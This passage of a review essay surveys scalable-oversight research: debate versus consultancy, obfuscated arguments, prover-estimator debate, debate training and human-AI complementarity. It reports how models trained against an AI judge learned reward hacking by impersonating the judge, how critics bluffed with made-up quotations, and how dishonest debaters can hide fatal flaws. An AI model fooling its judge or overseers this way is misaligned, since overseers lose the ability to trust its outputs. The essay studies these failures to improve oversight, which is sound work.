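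The argument that greater skill makes judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy works well for consultancy but is incomplete for debate, because dishonest debaters would improve too. It assumes that the honest side would gain more, which is debate's central claim, and a list of past mistakes can't establish that. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled students raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. These changes fit the argument, but neither was statistically reliable. GPT-4 and the students also differed in more than skill, because GPT-4's developers had trained it to be helpful and honest.

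In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on the same kind of stories. To vary persuasiveness, they had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which had not seen the story, pick the most convincing. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where it helped the wrong answer more than the right one.

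Jones and colleagues, whose participants each talked to a single assistant, suspect that true claims will lose their advantage over false ones as AI systems become more persuasive. The consultancy result is consistent with this, but the debate result suggests that an equally persuasive opponent can prevent it, at least when both sides can quote from a text.

With the most persuasive debaters, all GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues found these results:

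| Share of correct answers | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Setting aside every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the debated questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

An AI judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time, so an overseer who deferred to such a model's honest answer would have been right more often than the judges of the debates. Debate is useful when the overseer can't assume that the system will honestly report what it knows.

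### Hearing both sides

Two earlier experiments on the same stories found no benefit from arguments. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. The workers benefited from quotations chosen by people who had read the story, but adding a written argument for each answer gave no further benefit.

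*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments to test whether judges needed to see replies. Judges with up to five minutes per decision were right 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72% of the time when they also read the arguments and counterarguments. The difference could be due to chance.

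Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for the contrast with their own result. The earlier judges could skim the story and may have paid little attention to the debaters. They also could not question the debaters, though such questions made no difference in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Finally, the earlier debates had a fixed end, so the last speaker could lie knowing that no one could reply.

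Replies may matter less than this last explanation implies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two advocates never respond to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Much of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore seems to come from giving the judge a case for each answer. Refutation seems to add less, perhaps mainly on hard questions.

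All the successful experiments in this group gave the judge quotations guaranteed to be real. Khan and colleagues regard this guarantee as essential. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell.

### Unfamiliar science without a hidden text

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without that protection. They collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and computers capable of a billion billion calculations per second. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. They had no secret text and no tool for verifying quotations, so they could use only what the model knew.

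The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other was that the United States paid for exploratory research and later decided that such flights were not viable. After reading a debate over the two statements, or questioning a consultant who defended one of them, participants chose again.

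| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| **Debate, all** | **92** | **41.3%** | **57.6%** |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 38% | 34% |
| **Consultancy, all** | **80** | **51.3%** | **48.8%** |

Accuracy rose significantly with debate and did not rise with consultancy, in which people talked to one fluent advocate. Average confidence rose in both, and more with consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than with debate (from 58 to 68). People in consultancy became more confident without becoming more accurate, much like the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers.

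### What the low starting point contributes

The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because of the study's design, so it is not an estimate of what the public knows. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, and they kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses where necessary. Nearly half of the debate group therefore began with a belief that matched the false statement, and only 9 of those 45 people chose correctly.

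The debates evidently conveyed some real information, since 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 moved the other way. Because the group started low, anything that made people give up their first answer and guess would also have raised accuracy, from 41% to about 50%. But guessing would have led about half of the 38 people who began with the right answer to switch to the wrong one.

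The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks because the consultancy group started 10 points higher. After the sessions, 58% of one group and 49% of the other were right, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this size. The debate group's final score is also not reliably better than coin flipping.

Results from two further groups strengthen the case. Their members read the same kind of debate and answered alone before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other. Across these two groups and the original one, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debate moved 58 people to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This gain of 10 points is smaller than the original group's 16, but much less likely to be due to chance.

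Laypeople can learn something true from two AI systems that argue without verified evidence. But they were still wrong about four times in ten, which is far too often for anyone deciding what medicine to take. The judges' confidence helped a little to identify the better verdicts. In the two groups examined, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among judges who were at least 75% confident. A separate group, which answered a question on a different aspect of the same subject after the debate, was right 58% of the time, a result that could also be due to chance.

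The statements may also have been easier to judge than those an overseer would face. In one debate, the honest side mentions that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and many readers will vaguely remember Concorde. The man who takes lithium has no such memory to help him judge a claim about his kidneys. Carro and colleagues also required the other side to defend the false general belief throughout, which probably made some lies easier to spot. A debater free to choose its own lie would pick one that contradicts nothing the judge remembers.

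### AI judges and groups of judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a model trained to imitate them to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues therefore also tested eight AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Four other commercial models showed no significant change, though Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

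These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so the stronger ones had little to learn from the debates. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' work could not have known the hidden story's contents, and they gained a great deal from debate. The weakest models also favored whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the true side opened and 27% when the false side did. Presenting each debate in both orders would expose this bias but wouldn't make such a model a competent judge.

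To imitate human judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed the models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and slightly less accurate when it was false. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% when the assigned belief was false. Carro and colleagues caution that these results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, since the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if given strong reasons.

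Combining the votes of several human judges helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65%. If each judge is right with probability 0.586, the rate in the combined sample, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. Reaching 90% by voting would take more than 50 such judges, and even more in practice, because people who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake.

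Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. When groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the mix of models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9%. In panels that combined several models and personas, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28%.

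## Debate when the judge has the facts but reasons less well

In the most successful debate experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, so a genuine quotation could settle the question. When the judge can already see the whole problem, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, for instance by pointing out a step the judge would have overlooked.

Suppose the man who takes lithium has a packet of 500 mg paracetamol tablets with a stated limit of 4,000 mg a day. He also takes three sachets a day of a cold remedy whose label lists 1,000 mg of paracetamol per sachet. He gives both labels to an AI system, which tells him he can take eight tablets a day. A second system objects that the sachets add up to 3,000 mg, leaving room for only two tablets. He had all these facts from the start, but the objection shows him which sum to do, and he can do it himself.

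An AI system may reason better than its overseers about material that both can see, such as a proof or a computer program. A judge who can see the material might find the right answer alone, so debate has to do better than the unaided judge as well as better than consultancy. A judge who needs help with the reasoning may also struggle to tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Comparing debate with answering alone

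*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reports tests of debate on nine sets of two-option questions. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

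Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. It also beat the judge's unaided answers where only the debaters had the article. When judges had the same information as the debaters but were weaker, debate improved little or not at all on their unaided answers.

The win over consultancy is less impressive than it sounds, because the consultant again had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the model choose its own answer. In open consultancy, a wrong choice convinced judges as often as a right one. In open debate, where a second debater argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones. To see when this trade beats deference, suppose the system is right on a share *a* of questions, and the judge rejects a share *u* of its right answers and a share *v* of its wrong ones. With two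 options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the judge does better than deferring only if

*v* / *u* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The judge has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the system is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if the system is right 98% of the time.

These models are now old, and the judges may have had little training for the task. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models much more for answering questions than for weighing arguments.

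### When a critic is worth listening to

Experiments with newer models show more clearly when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a proposer model write a solution and argue for it. A critic model then examined the solution and argued for its own view of whether, and where, it was wrong, so neither model had to defend something it considered false. A weaker judge, who saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, labeled the solution right or wrong. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

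The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which an answer counts only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1. For right solutions, the F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the judge's "right" labels that are correct and *R* is the share of right solutions that the judge labels "right". Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, approving everything gives an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

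| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
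| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Chance could explain the last two results. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because consultancy worked better with that prompt.

In the three pairings that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions approved by judges by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. For training, reducing mistaken approvals is more useful than reducing mistaken rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards bad reasoning.

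Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that together separate the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who has seen only the solution. In the two failures, critic and judge were about equally good at this. All the debaters, including those in the failed pairings, were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone is not enough.

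The judge also has to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' explanations for correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it did so at least 88% of the time in both consultancy and full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. If the man with the two labels behaved like these judges, he would note that one system said eight tablets and the other said two, but would not add up the doses.

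Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two unsuccessful ones, so we can't tell from these five pairings which condition matters more. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, so some broader ability may explain both conditions.

The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. An overseer could therefore have got labels about as good by asking the critic directly, as long as the critic was honest. These critics had little incentive to be dishonest, because nobody had trained them to win.

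Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, a second independent proposer did not provide the same benefit as a critic. In the hidden-story experiments, two advocates who argued separately, without replying to each other, provided most of debate's advantage. But those advocates had to defend opposite answers, whereas two independent proposers may make the same mistake.

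Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the critic's advantage on the intended task before relying on debate. Measuring it requires problems with known answers, which an overseer may not have.

### Letting the experts change their minds

Debaters usually have to keep defending an answer even after hearing a good objection. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In their protocol, two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on. They have up to five turns, and in every turn each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends early if they agree. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

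Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows averages over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 20% |
| Debate | 49% |
| Two separate cases, no replies | 57% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 65% |

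A coin toss between the two answers would have been right half the time, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution did better than debate, but not better than always trusting the stronger of the two models. Its advantage over debate averaged 21 points with one pair of models and 4 with the other.

The judge had little influence on the outcome. The models agreed in about 98% of cases, and the judge accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607. Because more than a third of the final answers were wrong, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in many cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

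The judge's small role helps explain why the weakest judges benefited most. With one of the pairs, Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by how well they did unaided. The weakest group did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Judges who can't follow the argument lose little by accepting a consensus, but better judges miss what they might have learned from an unresolved dispute.

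Disagreement resolution assumes that the models are honest. Jiang and colleagues consider debate just as vulnerable to dishonest models, but in a debate the overseer at least sees that the models disagree. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model could persuade the other, and the overseer would see only that they agreed.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate depends on it being easier to refute a lie than to tell one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this can fail for long arguments, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates between people about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

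The debate about the number of primes up to 1,000 worked because the objector could count the primes in each half of the range and see which claim was false. Suppose the question is instead whether a certain number with 617 digits has any factors besides 1 and itself. It does, because it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test which establishes that factors exist, but the test doesn't reveal them, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater argues:

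1. Nothing in the lower half of the range from 2 to the number's square root divides it.
2. Nothing in the upper half of that range divides it.
3. It therefore has no factors.

One of the first two claims is false, and the honest debater knows this but can't tell which. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen half again, and they continue until they reach a single candidate factor. That candidate almost certainly does not divide the number, so the judge confirms this and wrongly sides with the dishonest debater.

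The honest debater's failure to refute a claim is therefore almost no evidence that the claim is true, even though both debaters have the same knowledge and the judge can see the whole question.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard but the proof behind the quick test is manageable. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if not. It argues for that claim, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, it either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false assumptions to support its answer.

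An honest argument about the same question can also be long and depend on every step. Every step the judge checks in it will be right, but so will nearly every step in the dishonest argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano considered this unreasonable to expect.

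Checking steps at random works only if flaws are common. If a share *φ* of the steps in a very long argument is flawed, *m* random checks find at least one flaw with probability

1 − (1 − *φ*)ᵐ.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. If 1% of an argument's steps are flawed, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a flaw, but if there is only one flaw in a million steps, the same chance requires 950,000 checks.

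### Writing the whole argument out

One remedy is to make the debater write down every step. Earlier theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could find any flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

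Suppose one system drafts a 5,000-sentence contract and justifies each sentence. A second system reads everything and objects to one sentence, and a lawyer rules on that sentence and perhaps a few related ones. After training, users can run the same debate without the lawyer and trust the draft if the second system finds no flaw.

The argument about the 617-digit number fails under these rules because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check for every possible factor, and it could never finish.

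The guarantee covers only problems where a model can write an argument that people could check in full given enough time. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write such an argument for a layperson, because their confidence rests partly on experience.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two competing systems because standard results about checking a single system do not hold when the computation relies on human judgment as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-system protocols for such computations.

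### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out gives up one of debate's attractions, which is that it can settle a large question by examining a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep this feature by giving the objector an easier job. It no longer has to find the flaw and only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. In outline:

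1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives its probability of being true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

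The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

Suppose the prover splits the search for factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains one. The estimator replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, although the number certainly has a factor. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for some range, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten. On average it gains

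0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting the other way also averages zero, so the prover can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each side. An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, even if the prover's subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover and must be able to consult a copy of it. The computation it needs grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

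An honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims that come up and its argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being judged wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4.

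A proof is more fragile because it needs every step. Suppose the prover halves a proof of about 1,000 steps ten times to reach a single step. Each division has a *ρ* of 2, since the claim fails if either half does. With *d* divisions, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ of the most it could win in the last round, or 1/2,048 in this case. The guarantee still holds, but noise in training could easily hide such a small reward.

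An honest prover with no stable argument loses even when its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish honest but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. Three of the authors also found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to act as estimators and provers. The estimators' probabilities did not reliably improve, and the provers barely adapted. The models were small, and the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments.

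### Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but most experiments have tested it on models not trained to debate. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task well. If an AI judge provides the reward, fooling the judge may be easier than solving the problem.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its answers were right. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solution also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before deciding.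 The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Training never changed the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, and the solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

On problems not used in training, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on an answer key. After the peak, the judge without a critic approved more and more solutions as fewer of them were right, while accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain in peak accuracy, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

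Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, this impersonation did not appear late in training. The researchers also tried having the solver write its work in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

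The task may have understated what a critic can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. Even after a critic found a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. But mathematics has clear errors to point to, and Kenton and colleagues do not know whether the benefit would carry over to tasks that involve value judgments.

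### Critics that learn to fool the judge

The critic also had an incentive to mislead the judge, since it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. In early trials, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though the limit made subtle errors harder to explain. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this.

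Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to mention only errors that mattered. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it sometimes objected to ambiguities in the question instead.

The critic bluffed much more when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. It regularly made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, replies had made no difference, perhaps because those critics had not learned to bluff.

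In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

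Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another group's concurrent experiment, which used easier mathematics problems and a model that could already solve most of them. Training made the solutions more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and exploitation of the judge worsened.

The solver's solutions can improve even as the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge ends up approving 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution is five times as likely to be rewarded, so the reward still favors correct solutions. But an overseer who used the same debates to decide which solutions to accept would reject 90% of the correct ones.

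## Combining human and AI judgements that fail on different items

In step checking and debate, the overseer evaluates a system's answer. The overseer can also answer the question independently and then use a rule to choose between the two answers. The sandwiching participants who answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest would have been following a simple rule of this kind. If people and models are wrong on different items, a good rule can be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this potential gain complementarity.

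Suppose a pharmacy assistant and an AI system answer the same ten questions about painkillers, and each gets seven right. If both miss the same three, choosing between their answers can't improve the score. If they miss different ones, someone who always picked the correct answer would get all ten right.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect chooser

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, divide the disagreements into two kinds. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of items that the human gets right and the model gets wrong. The risk, *R*, is the share that the human gets wrong and the model gets right. A perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever either party has it, so its accuracy is

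model accuracy + Ω = human accuracy + *R*.

Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of Ω and *R*. A real chooser outperforms the model only if it assigns people more opportunity items than risk items.

To measure these quantities, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages from an AI system, deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and judging claims about other cultures. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three raters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the items divide as follows:

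| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **Humans wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Humans scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, while a perfect chooser, which picks the correct answer whenever either has it, would score 78.0%. Humans were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been 21.7% (0.625 × 0.347), so the errors overlapped a good deal. But humans complemented the models better than the models complemented each other. On the held-out test items, a perfect chooser would score 78% to 79% when pairing humans with either Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash, and 75% when pairing the two models.

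The size of the opportunity partly reflects how Shi and colleagues chose the tasks. They required a screening model to score below 70%, and they most often rejected sets of questions because models already did too well on them. The opportunity would be smaller on ordinary work that models mostly get right.

Guessing also creates opportunity, because on a question with two options a coin toss is right on half of the model's errors. In one task, which was to predict which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, Sonnet scored 53% on the test items, humans 46% and a perfect chooser 70%. Replacing the humans with a coin toss would have raised the perfect chooser's score to about 77%. A large opportunity is therefore weak evidence that people know something the model doesn't.

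Consistent patterns in the disagreements are better evidence. On household tasks with clearly specified actions, humans correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that humans accepted. Humans also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that humans accepted. Refusing whenever the humans refused would therefore have corrected many more errors than it introduced.

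### Assistance that removes the corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping the raters. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the rater chose an answer. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers. The rater also answered the remaining questions and reviewed a final answer Gemini put together.

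| Human accuracy | Sonnet's candidates: without | with | Gemini's subtasks: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, but people with assistance were right far less often on the items where the model was wrong. The average hides this because it mixes two different things. If the model is right on a share *a* of items, and people are right on a share *q*₁ of those and *q*₀ of the others, their overall accuracy is

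*aq*₁ + (1 − *a*)*q*₀.

Human accuracy can stay the same or rise even when *q*₀ falls, provided *q*₁ rises enough. But the opportunity is (1 − *a*)*q*₀, which depends only on the items the model gets wrong. With Gemini's subtasks, human accuracy was 2 points higher, yet the perfect chooser's score was about 5 points lower, at 71% instead of 77%. A person who copied every answer from a model better than themselves would become more accurate but would correct none of the model's errors.

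Raters lost some of the corrections when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate on the list was right. On the deception questions, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate in only 11% of these cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons probably swayed them. With the subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

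In one case, a trading program bought shares after repeated insider tips and then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters. The answer key is debatable, since the program also denied acting directly on the tips. But if the key is right, the assistance led three raters to repeat the model's mistake on an item that the other raters judged correctly without help.

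These comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the drop. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning participants to them. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the effects of the method and the model can't be separated. On one set of factual questions, the models being scored had a search tool but the assistants did not, which may help explain why accuracy there was 26 points lower with Sonnet's candidates. Still, the drop on model errors was large with both methods, and it fits the earlier finding that people who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones too.

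### Routing by confidence

Even without assistance, someone has to decide which answers to take from people and which from the model. Routing makes that choice by an automatic rule, usually based on confidence. One rule takes the answer from the person or the model, whichever is more confident. Another uses the model's answer unless its confidence falls below a threshold. A program can measure the model's confidence by prompting it for an estimate, or by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

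Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing. The best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even though they chose that rule using the test results. Results were slightly better when all 3,163 test items were pooled. With Sonnet and unassisted people, the best rule raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, but choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 79.1%.

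A rule needs to be quite discriminating to do much better. Take the opportunity of 12.7% and the risk of 15.5%, and suppose a rule sends people 60% of the opportunity items and 40% of the risk items. It gains

0.6 × 12.7 − 0.4 × 15.5 = 1.4 points.

A rule that is right about 60% of the disagreements therefore captures only about a ninth of the opportunity.

Confidence is a poor guide to these disagreements because models are often confidently wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples for 39 items that people had got right, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. Adjusting the confidence scores to match actual accuracy on average does not help much, because it may leave right and wrong answers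 in nearly the same order.

Choosing between human and model answers by the type of question did no better. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a list of the kinds of question that people had answered better than a model in an earlier study, then had it read each question and choose whether to use the human or the model answer. Averaged over the eight tasks, this method scored about 1 point below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

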